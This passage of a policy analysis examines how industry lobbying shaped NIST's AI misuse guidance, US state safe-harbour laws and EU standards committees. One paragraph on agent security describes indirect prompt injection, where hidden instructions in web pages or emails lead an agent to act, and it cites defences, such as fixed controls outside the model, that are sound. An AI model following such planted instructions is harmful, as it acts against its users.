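The deletion weakened another clause. In the first draft, a developer should consider leaving a "margin of safety" between the estimated risk and the most risk it would tolerate. The second draft puts the margin between the estimated risk and the real-world risk, so a developer can allow for errors in its estimate without setting a limit on risk.

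The letters are an even weaker explanation for the change on red teams. Neither association asked for it, and *Response to US AI Safety Institute's Request for Comment*, by Bommasani, Wan and colleagues, called for stronger guidance on third-party evaluations. The institute added a passage on the value of outside evaluators and auditors, but it also lowered the burden of proof. Originally, before calling misuse unlikely, a developer had to verify that a well-resourced red team had tried and failed. Under the second draft, the developer evaluates whether such a team can succeed. One innocent explanation is that few outsiders know enough to test a model for help with biological weapons.

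On disclosure, the associations got part of what they wanted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked NIST to clarify that developers need not publish their risk documentation, because publication could help attackers. The second draft describes the documentation as being for "internal record-keeping or external information sharing" and lets developers restrict sensitive details to national security authorities. This is close to the Chamber's request, although the first draft had already allowed sharing with "select parties". SIIA also criticised two qualifications in the clause on transparency reports as too broad. The institute kept both, along with the advice to make the reports public.

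SIIA asked NIST to label as "aspirational" every practice for which no technical guidance exists. In the second draft, NIST nonetheless changed its definition of an objective from an "aspirational outcome" to the firmer-sounding "target outcome". It also added a footnote acknowledging that current science may not allow developers to achieve some objectives fully.

The second draft kept or expanded other safety content. Developers should still adjust or halt development if they cannot control the risk of theft, but the draft now ties this advice to their learning that the risk has increased. The channel for reporting misuse, originally for employees and contractors, is now also open to the public. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) had asked for a way to report incidents after release.

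The largest improvement is the new appendices, which describe ways to measure dangerous capabilities, such as comparing how well novices do a laboratory task with and without a model's help, and give separate advice on chemical, biological and cyber risks. SIIA had asked for technical guidance on each practice, and the Chamber had complained that the first draft did not explain how to conduct red-teaming, so in this case the associations were asking for changes that would make the document more usable.

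### Requests from every side

The changes that NIST did announce are harder to credit to anyone in particular, because so many groups wanted them.

The clearest example is marginal risk, the extra danger a model adds to what people can already do without it. If a chatbot gives a recipe that anyone can find with a search engine, its marginal risk is small. The Chamber and SIIA urged NIST to use this standard, as did TechFreedom's *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models* and the AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched in 2023. All four could cite a July 2024 report by another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which had adopted the standard for open models. NIST had already told developers in its first draft to compare a model with the other tools available to an attacker, and it applies the idea throughout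 the second draft.

Measuring marginal risk is a sensible way to avoid blaming AI for old dangers, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. The second draft includes existing models in the baseline, along with other tools already available. If each developer compares its new model with last year's, each increase in risk may look small while the total keeps rising.

The other common complaint was about the draft's treatment of open-weight models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately, change it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take them back. Mozilla's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* described the first draft as focused on models from closed developers in big technology companies. A research fellow at the Mercatus Center (2024) said the draft treated open-source AI as "something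 of an inconvenient afterthought".

The institute added "if necessary" to the name of the objective on model theft, because a model that is free to download doesn't need to be stolen. It also replaced a warning that releasing weights can severely limit a developer's options for monitoring and responding to misuse with advice to consider offering a model through a controlled online service first. The second draft still notes that developers cannot undo a release of weights.

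The Chamber, SIIA and the AI Alliance also objected that the first draft put too much responsibility on the original developer. They wanted guidance for the companies that host, adapt and sell access to models, as did Bommasani and colleagues. The second draft has a new section on eight groups, from cloud providers to the public. Most of the section's specific advice is worded as things these groups "can" do, and developers remain the draft's main audience. The new section is an improvement where a downstream company is better placed than the developer to see misuse, such as an app maker whose customers use a model for fraud.

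The AI Alliance later wrote that NIST had "adopted many of our recommendations". The Center for AI Policy campaigned for stricter AI safety rules, and its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) also welcomed "several changes aligned with our earlier feedback". Both statements can be true, but neither proves that the group that made it caused a change.

In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI that escapes human control, noted the need for future guidance on accidents and on misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. The second draft of NIST AI 800-1 still covered only deliberate misuse by people.

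The document is still a draft, though developers can use it. President Trump revoked Biden's order five days after the institute released the second version, and comments closed in March 2025. NIST mentions no final text in its announcement. In a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, Werner (2024) still calls it a draft, and no final version appears to have followed by early December.

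### Securing AI agents

In early 2026 CAISI asked the public how to secure AI agents, systems that take actions such as running code, sending email or paying bills. This time the request also covered harm from misaligned models that no attacker has tampered with. Cybersecurity Dive reported more than 930 comments, but *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) counted just over 80 substantive ones, so the larger number mostly reflects public interest.

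The trade associations largely agreed that NIST's guidance should be flexible. TechNet, which represents technology companies, warned against "premature, overly prescriptive, or one-size-fits-all requirements". The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute asked for "voluntary and technology-agnostic" guidance with practical examples. ACT, an association of app developers, added that NIST should not assume every company has the resources of a giant cloud provider.

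TechNet offered aviation as a model because aviation regulators set standards for outcomes without mandating uniform designs. The comparison supports flexibility better than voluntary guidance, because aviation standards are binding and a regulator must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers.

Many companies and researchers made more specific proposals. They most often raised the threat of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads and follows. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cited attacks that beat existing defences more than 90% of the time. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others therefore wanted at least one layer of control outside the model that always applies fixed rules. Such a layer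 could, for instance, block every payment above $500, whatever the model had read.

Cognition, which makes a coding agent, wanted agents to run in virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer. It considered containers, a lighter form of isolation, less safe because they share the core of the host's operating system. Princeton researchers argued that agents in critical infrastructure need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, well above the reliability they saw in current agents. Anthropic and Microsoft said that federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that causes harm using access its owner gave it.

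Some associations also filed specific comments. Trade associations will accept a good deal of technical detail if it remains advice. BSA, the software association, named four threats and advised companies to catalogue each agent's permissions and monitor its behaviour in real time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, joined the call for controls outside the model.

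Technical detail can also serve a commercial interest. Okta, which sells identity management, wanted NIST to treat agents as "first-class digital identities". That may well be good security, and it would also enlarge Okta's market. Wallsten and Lam warn that whichever identity design NIST chooses could become the default that every other company has to build for. They add that voluntary guidance tends to gain force through negligence lawsuits, government contracts and insurance.

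Wallsten and Lam nevertheless think capture is unlikely for now, because the filings come from many kinds of company and no single one could define the framework. Their argument is persuasive for disputes over design, where identity vendors and cloud providers want different things. It is less persuasive on whether guidance should be voluntary, because companies with different products can easily agree on that.

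Wallsten and Lam work at the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that has received funding from technology and communications companies, including Google, which also filed comments. Their reassurance about capture therefore comes from an organisation with ties to the industry. The funding does not make their summary wrong, and readers can check it against the filings it links to.

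As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have issued security guidance for agents based on these comments. Its November draft report on attacks against AI systems addresses a related subject. Until NIST publishes a text on agents, the filings show only what each group wanted.

### Zero drafts

NIST has also started to write early drafts for standards bodies. Under a pilot project announced in March 2025, it develops these "zero drafts" with public comments and then submits them to a standards body as a starting point. NIST said the project aims to speed up AI standards and let more people take part. The first topics were testing and the documentation of AI models and datasets.

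A zero draft lets the United States bring an already written text to an international committee, and it moves some of the lobbying to an earlier stage. A company that gets a phrase into the zero draft does not have to persuade the committee to add it, and its opponents must argue for removing it.

NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), the plan for the documentation standard, contains templates for describing a model and its data. NIST asked reviewers which parts should be "required, recommended, or merely informative suggestions". Before the committee had begun work, NIST was therefore inviting companies to say which duties they would accept.

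The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) replied in October 2025. It praised the model template as flexible, but asked for "less prescriptive language" throughout and for NIST to leave out three items:

- the types of algorithm used
- the model's size in parameters
- the hyperparameters, which are settings such as how quickly a model adjusts during training

It called these items potentially sensitive and ambiguous. It also warned that detailed records of training data could breach licences and expose companies to lawsuits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had commented on the testing outline a month earlier.

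The request about size would directly affect safety work, because NIST AI 800-1 applies to models with "at least tens of billions of parameters", and an outsider who does not know a model's size cannot easily tell whether the guidance covers it. But size is a poor guide to danger, as the guidance acknowledges, and competitors could learn something from knowing a model's size. NIST could settle this by asking developers for a size range or having them give the exact figure only to auditors.

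BSA (2025) suggested something similar for the whole standard, with tiers of documentation and more protection for proprietary information. By contrast, CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the center, a digital rights group, asked for clearer guidance on documenting whole systems, which can include filters, tools and other software around a model.

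### Reporting to the White House

The White House, like industry, is an outside influence on CAISSI. In October 2026 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre.

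In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had no permanent leader. The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its research on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why.

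Some critics worry that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. If so, companies could influence the centre by lobbying the officials above it. Others think that closer ties to the President could bring the centre more prominence and money. OpenAI, whose models the centre might test, has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support.

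The move could make some lobbying easier to trace, because Kratsios's and Cairncross's offices are both in the Executive Office of the President, whose staff the lobbying law covers. If the three officials take posts there, a lobbyist privately asking them to weaken a test could become a reportable contact, but it would not if they keep their NIST posts and report to the White House informally.

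## State laws that reward following a voluntary framework

A legislature can give advice legal force by naming it in a statute. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework remains voluntary when a statute names it, but a company that follows it may be safer in court than one that doesn't. Lawyers use the term "safe harbour" for a provision that protects a company for following a named standard or framework.

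The idea is older than AI law. Since 2018, an Ohio company sued over a data breach has been able to argue that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. This is an affirmative defence, so the company can escape liability even if the accusation is true, but it has to prove that its programme conformed. The European Union gives a similar benefit to companies that follow standards it has commissioned.

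### Colorado's defence

In May 2024 Colorado passed an AI Act covering systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. The act required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, such as a hiring tool unlawfully disfavouring older applicants. Companies that used these systems, called deployers, could demonstrate reasonable care by running a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Developers and deployers also had an affirmative defence if the attorney general sued them.

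The wording of that defence changed as the bill moved through the legislature. The table compares three versions: the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) as introduced, the Assembly's text of an amendment for the Senate Judiciary Committee, and the enacted wording as set out by IRMI, an insurance industry publisher.

| Part of the defence | As introduced | Committee amendment | As enacted |
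|---|---|---|---|
| Named documents | NIST's framework | NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 |
| How the company finds the violation | Feedback or adversarial testing | Feedback, adversarial testing or internal review | Feedback, adversarial testing or internal review |
| Time to cure it | 60 days | 60 days | No set time |
| Proof for the attorney general | Notice of the cure, and evidence that any harm has been mitigated | Notice of the cure, and evidence that any harm has been mitigated | None specified |

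Adding ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, made the defence harder to use, because the word "and" seems to require a company to follow both documents. Internal review made the defence easier to use, since a company's own staff could find the violation without a complaint or an attack-style test. Dropping the deadline and the proof of mitigation diluted the requirements. The company still had to cure the violation, but no longer had to show that it had dealt with the harm already done.

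### Who wanted the wording

Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez introduced the bill on 10 April 2024, with the NIST defence already in it. The committee first took it up on 24 April, according to Hall Evans' *2024 End of Session Report CO Property Casualty Insurance* (2024), and it passed the House two weeks later. Whoever suggested the defence must have done so before the bill was public, unless the drafters copied a model such as Ohio's.

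Colorado's lobbying records, unlike federal filings, include the lobbyist's position on a bill. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a bill-tracking page, lists the security company ADT as seeking amendments from 19 April and the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado as doing so from 24 April. Amazon's lobbyists were only monitoring the bill.

These entries show who lobbied while the text changed, but not which clauses they discussed. ADT could have asked for a looser defence and the civil liberties group for a tighter one, but the register isn't evidence that either did. Consultancies that help companies meet ISO/IEC 42001 stood to gain from its inclusion, which gives them a motive but doesn't show that they lobbied for it. The bill versions document the dilution, but linking it to any intermediary is conjecture.

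### Repeal

On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which dropped the defence for following a framework. The new law relies mainly on notices to consumers, explanations of adverse decisions and a chance of human review. Complying with it "does not constitute a defense" to breaking another law.

When Colorado amended its AI law, companies lost a legal defence along with the duties it covered. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by EPIC, a privacy group critical of the change, lists the duty of care and the required risk management programmes among the deletions. The legislature adopted "nearly verbatim" a proposal from a working group that the governor had created in October 2025, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Most companies probably came out ahead, because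 without a duty of care they have little need for a defence against claims that they breached it.

Most of the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so on a literal reading the old defence remains law until then. It has little practical value because a federal court blocked enforcement of the 2024 act on 27 April 2026, two months before the act was due to apply (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). A pending lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could also delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

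The next contest is over the attorney general's rules, which may clarify when a system "materially influences" a decision, the test for whether the law covers it. In *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act*, Lieberman (2026) told readers of the law firm Nixon Peabody that companies had a "narrow window" to shape key definitions. The attorney general must take written comments and hold at least one public hearing, so outsiders will be able to see more of this lobbying than of a private meeting with NIST staff.

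### The Texas clause

Texas has a similar clause in force. Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 149 in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*.

Under the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers its own violation through certain means, including feedback, testing and following state agency guidelines. Internal review also counts, but only if the company "substantially complies" with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework. A company that finds the violation through red-teaming doesn't have to follow a framework to qualify. The clause doesn't protect a company that follows NIST's profile but discovers no violation.

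Unlike Colorado's law, the clause also does not require a company to cure the violation. Read literally, the defence could protect a company that found a violation and did nothing about it, though a court might well resist that reading. A separate section gives companies 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them. The attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for each violation that cannot be cured.

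The NIST clause is less valuable than it looks because the law prohibits little that a company would do by accident. For example, it bans developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and unequal results alone do not prove intent.

State Representative Giovanni Capriglione, who sponsored the Texas bill, contrasted it with Colorado's law. Yet both defences list feedback, adversarial testing and internal review. The similar wording suggests that the Texas drafters borrowed from Colorado or that both used a common model, but it does not show who proposed the clause.

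Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the NIST profile, as Colorado's referred to the "latest version" of the framework. If NIST removes material on misinformation from the profile, as the Trump administration's AI Action Plan implies it should, a Texas company could qualify by following the shorter text, without a vote in the Texas legislature. Enforcement may change sooner. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and according to WilmerHale's *2026 State Attorney General Elections* (2026), Democrats won that office from the Republicans in November 2026.

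### California's duty to describe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, instead requires large frontier developers to publish their own safety frameworks. The law applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and this requirement covers those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each framework must describe, among other things, how the developer approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

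A developer can satisfy that clause by explaining that it uses only part of NIST's framework. It gets no immunity for following the framework and faces no penalty for choosing something else. SB 53 goes further than NIST by requiring developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, but each developer chooses its own thresholds.

The developer must then follow what it has published, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The clause on standards requires so little that it is poor evidence of lobbying in either direction. The duty to follow the published document matters more, because it gives a developer a reason to promise only what it is sure to do.

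### A worked example

Suppose Colorado's 2024 act were fully in force and a developer sold software that ranks job applicants. The developer adopts NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. It records its risk tolerance: the software may shortlist women at a rate as low as 70% of the rate for men. In tests, the software shortlists women at 72% of the rate for men, so the developer releases it.

An employer uses the software to screen 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and it shortlists 200 men and 144 women. At the men's rate, it would have shortlisted 56 more women. The employer complains, and the developer retrains the model until the two rates nearly match. The attorney general sues over the original version, and the developer invokes the defence.

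A court could check a good deal of this:

- whether the developer wrote down its tolerance before release
- whether it ran the tests it claims to have run, and what they showed
- whether it gave someone responsibility for the risk
- whether the employer's complaint led it to the problem
- whether the new version works better

The developer does well on every point, but the court could not determine from NIST's framework whether a 70% limit was acceptable. A developer that set its limit at 95% would have followed the framework equally well. The attorney general could cite NIST's call for a "reasonable" tolerance, but the framework provides no number to support the argument.

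The court would have to look elsewhere for a threshold. In hiring, it could use federal guidelines from 1978, which took a ratio of selection rates below 80% as a sign of adverse impact. For a newer danger, such as a chatbot that helps someone make a weapon, the court may have only the competing opinions of expert witnesses.

The requirement to find and cure the violation protects people more in this case than the reference to NIST does. Staff who compared a result of 72% with a limit of 70% would have recorded a pass and missed the violation, so the developer qualifies for the defence only because its customer complained. A company that sets a loose tolerance can therefore lose the defence. But retraining the model does not help the 56 women. The bill as introduced would also have required evidence that the developer had mitigated the harm, perhaps by getting the employer to reconsider them.

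The defence applied only to actions by the attorney general (FindLaw, *§ 6-1-1706. Enforcement by attorney general*), so the women could still bring their own discrimination claims. In Texas, the attorney general would first have to prove that the developer intended to discriminate, and would probably fail to do so before the NIST framework became relevant.

### Law firms as advisers

Most companies learn about such provisions from client alerts, the short notices that law firms publish about new laws. In 2024, Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law* described the act as having "strong safe harbors". A lawyer can then turn the framework, which NIST wrote for engineers and managers, into a compliance programme by comparing each item with what the client already does and assigning staff to fill the gaps. The programme also includes keeping records that a litigator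 can show to a court to support the defence.

The alerts can also make a defence sound broader than it is. Manatt's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High Risk AI* described a defence for companies that find and cure violations "or otherwise demonstrate adherence" to a framework, but the statute required both. A client relying on that description could have believed that adopting NIST's framework was enough.

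Compliance programmes can outlast the laws that prompted them. Benesch's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (June 2026), published a month after Colorado repealed its defence, advised companies to build AI governance frameworks that could withstand scrutiny from several states at once. Attorneys general were already using consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws against AI companies, and a record of careful risk management may help in those cases even without a formal safe harbour. Law firms earn fees from building these programmes, so they have a financial interest in recommending them.

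They are more cautious about public promises. WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), told companies on 17 November to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check them for consistency with what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The advice was timely because six large AI companies had signed a White House plan on audits and internal controls in September (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), and Democrats had just won control of Congress. A nervous company could easily take the advice as a reason to keep its commitments vague, though WilmerHale did not recommend that.

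Companies have a legal reason to be cautious about making promises, because a promise can become a misleading statement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) warned that companies that break their public pledges could face action by the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. States have almost identical powers, according to *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*.

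### Does fear of liability make commitments vaguer?

The argument is plausible. A regulator can disprove "we test every model for help with biological weapons before release" by finding one untested model, but it would struggle to disprove "we prioritise research on biological risk". A company that fears a deception case therefore has good reason to make the second statement. The 2023 pledges fit this pattern, using words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" that gave the companies latitude in how they complied.

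But the pledges would probably have been vague even if no company had feared a lawsuit. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Tech Brew (2023) that their vagueness could reflect what the companies were willing to agree to. Seven competitors also had to accept the same text, and nobody had settled how to measure many of the risks.

A better test would compare the same developer's commitments before and after the legal risk rose. SB 53 makes this possible because it attached penalties to documents that several developers were already publishing voluntarily. If liability makes commitments vaguer, numbers and firm deadlines should have disappeared from those documents around January 2026, while commitments the law doesn't cover should have stayed the same. Without such a comparison, the claim is plausible given lawyers' incentives, but unproven.

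Liability can also push companies to keep more precise records. Colorado put the burden of proof on the company, so a company that wanted to use the defence needed dated test results and a clear account of what it had fixed. Companies will probably keep detailed private files and make cautious public statements. But an attorney general may demand the private files. The Texas act lets the attorney general ask for the metrics a company uses and the limitations it knows about, which could discourage a company from writing down an embarrassing tolerance.

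### The reward for a soft framework

The best argument for these defences is that they encourage companies to test their own systems for faults. Without protection, the test report may become the main evidence against the company, so its lawyers may prefer that nobody run the test. Colorado and Texas partly reversed that incentive by rewarding companies that look for violations. A named framework also gives a small company some idea of what a court will expect, at a lower cost than commissioning its own legal theory of reasonable care.

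The drawback is that a safe harbour makes weak wording in the framework it names more valuable to companies. Suppose NIST considered adding a recommendation that companies publish their risk tolerance. A company that disliked this could ignore it if the framework were only advice. But if following the framework supports a legal defence, ignoring the recommendation could forfeit that defence, so the company's trade association would have more reason to ask NIST to leave it out.

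NIST published the original framework more than a year before Colorado's bill, so this incentive can't explain why the framework has no thresholds. It could affect the revision that the Trump administration ordered in 2025, but the reward is currently small because Colorado has repealed its defence and the Texas clause is narrow. The reward would grow if a large state or Congress offered broad immunity for following the framework.

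A legislature could reduce the problem by naming a fixed version of the framework, so that later edits would not change the defence without its approval, but AI changes quickly and the fixed version would soon be out of date. The legislature could instead keep the link to the latest version but require a company to publish its tolerance and test results before it can use the defence. Courts would still have no official threshold, but customers and rival developers could see, before anyone was harmed, which companies had set theirs unusually low.

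## The European standards for high-risk AI

Companies gain more from following a standard under EU law than under Colorado's repealed defence or the Texas clause. Under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, a company that follows certain European standards counts as having met the legal requirements those standards cover. EU law calls this the presumption of conformity. A company can rely on it from the day it puts a product on sale, not only if it is taken to court.

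The act sets detailed duties for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or helps run a power grid. (A separate code of practice covers general-purpose models.) Providers must manage risk, check their data, keep logs, arrange human oversight and make their systems accurate and secure. For most high-risk systems, the provider assesses its own compliance, so the text it checks itself against matters a great deal.

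The AI Act leaves much of the detail to others. Article 9, for instance, requires a provider to reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to an "acceptable" level. Suppose exam-marking software gives 3% of dyslexic pupils a lower mark than they deserve. The provider can't tell from the act whether 3% is acceptable, or how many pupils it should test the software on before trusting that figure.

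### From the law to the committee

Since 1985 EU legislators have usually limited product safety laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to three European standards bodies. CEN covers most products, CENELEC covers electrical ones, and ETSI covers telecommunications. A harmonised standard is one they write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission explains that such a standard brings the presumption of conformity only after the Commission has assessed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

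Before the AI Act, harmonised standards dealt with matters like the flammability of toys. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, researchers at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris whom Corporate Europe Observatory cites, observe that the Act is the first law to use them to show compliance with fundamental rights.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI, more than a year before the act became law. The work went to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the two bodies had set up in June 2021. Experts draft the standards in its five working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers and try to reach consensus.

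National standards bodies, such as AFNOR in France and DIN in Germany, hold the votes. Each runs a "mirror committee" that follows JTC 21's work and decides the country's position. Companies pay a membership fee to join. When a draft is ready, it goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment and the national bodies vote. Approval depends on both the number of national bodies in favour and the population of their countries. A second ballot, the Formal Vote, normally follows.

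EU law gives a special right to take part in standards work to four organisations, which represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. They are known in the field as the Annex III organisations, after the part of the law that describes them. According to CEN-CENELEC (2026), they can see working documents, send experts to any working group and comment on drafts, but are only observers on technical committees. This means they cannot vote against the finished text, though they can persuade a working group to change a clause during drafting.

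The Commission left ETSI out of its request, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. Unlike CEN and CENELEC, ETSI lets companies join directly and vote, with weights linked to their turnover. Corporate Europe Observatory reports the Commission's motive in only one sentence, so the claim needs some caution. The Commission may also have preferred a committee that was already working on AI.

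The EU changed the voting rules at about the same time. Under Regulation 2022/2480, adopted in December 2022 and applicable since July 2023, only representatives of the national standards bodies can accept or refuse a Commission request, or adopt, revise or withdraw the standards that result. This mattered most at ETSI, because national bodies already held the votes at CEN and CENELEC. Companies may still draft and comment at all three.

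Neither step kept large foreign companies out of AI standard-setting. A company with an office in France can join AFNOR's mirror committee and help decide how France votes, and the reform made that route more valuable.

### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added others whom members had named in posts, checked conference profiles and similar pages, and found 143 people in total.

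| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55%. More than half of the company representatives work for European firms, usually one per firm. Nearly a quarter work for American firms, which tend to send several people. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei each had four current employees on the list. At least two members worked for DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association in Brussels.

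Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that the list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every membership. It sees no reason to assume that people in one group were more likely than others to mention JTC 21 online, but this is doubtful, since consultants looking for clients have more reason than civil servants to advertise a seat on the committee. The European Commission put the membership at more than 200 in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). If it was exactly 200, the list missed 57 people, and the true share of companies and consultancies could be from 39% to 68%.

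The Commission accepted in that response that industry had the majority. A year later it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The Commission relied on a survey from spring 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports that 146 of 195 eligible people replied and that the results may not be representative. If just over half of those 146 came from outside industry, the share among all 195 could be anywhere from 38% to 63%.

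The two counts are therefore compatible, and neither establishes who has the majority. They also use different categories. A self-employed consultant might count as an "independent" in the survey, while Corporate Europe Observatory would have grouped the same person with the consultancies.

### One company, several countries

A headcount also doesn't show how companies use their seats. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several mirror committees and send an employee to JTC 21 from each. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting at which people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions. It looked like consensus until the expert realised that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen an expert defend a comment by a company colleague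 who represented another country.

A company that has no office in a country can pay a consultant based there to represent it. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large companies do this, but they gave no names or contracts. The rules would make the practice hard to detect, because participants at a JTC 21 meeting learn only a speaker's name and country, and consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. The code of conduct also bars participants who use information from a meeting from revealing other attendees' identities or employers without prior consent.

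The Commission can't supply the missing information from its own files. It told the Ombudsman that the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but no other affiliation. A published membership list would therefore show that a consultant was appointed by the Irish body, for example, but not that they worked for an American cloud company.

Few mirror committees publish their membership. Among those that do, Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry had more than half the seats in France, Britain and the Netherlands. Civil society had 4% in France and two of 89 members in Britain, which still takes part in European standards work after Brexit. The Dutch committee had more branches of Philips than civil society organisations.

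Some countries also choose company employees to lead their delegations. Microsoft staff regularly led at least three, including Ireland's, and a JTC 21 plenary was held at Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024, shortly before the EU adopted the AI Act. The Commission replied that national bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue, and that the next plenary took place at a university in Bath. A head of delegation must present the position agreed by the mirror committee, so Ireland's vote does not simply reflect Microsoft's view. But the head can still decide, for instance, when to ask an awkward question or how strongly to support a proposal.

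The Commission repeated to the Ombudsman that standards work needs industry's technical knowledge, and added that companies are the main users of the standards. Both are good reasons to have engineers from AI companies in the working groups, but they don't justify keeping an engineer's employer secret or letting a company speak through several delegations.

Money accounts for some of the imbalance. The EU gives the consumer group ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part, and gives the trade unions' confederation €366,000. A non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to documents. ANEC still has experts in every working group, and large technology companies do not hold every important position. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes the group that drafts the standards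 on risk management and quality management, and a convenor leads the search for consensus.

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The clearest known dispute in JTC 21 was over whether Europe needed its own quality management standard. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, had already written ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that Colorado named in its 2024 act.

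An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that American participants and large technology companies had pushed hard for JTC 21 to rely on ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17. Marta Janczarski, a Microsoft employee, had edited the standard at SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the item. Such overlap is common. Of the seven ISO/IEC standards on JTC 21's work programme with a named editor, company employees edited six. American companies also take part in SC 42 through the US delegation, and ITI houses that delegation's secretariat.

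Companies had ordinary commercial reasons to want the international text. A company that sells in forty countries would rather run one management system than two, and some had already built theirs around ISO/IEC 42001. CEN and CENELEC also have agreements with ISO and IEC that give international standards priority, provided they meet European legislative and market requirements. By the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were copies of international ones.

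The objection was that ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet the legal requirements, first because it defined risk differently from the AI Act. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad for an organisation, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

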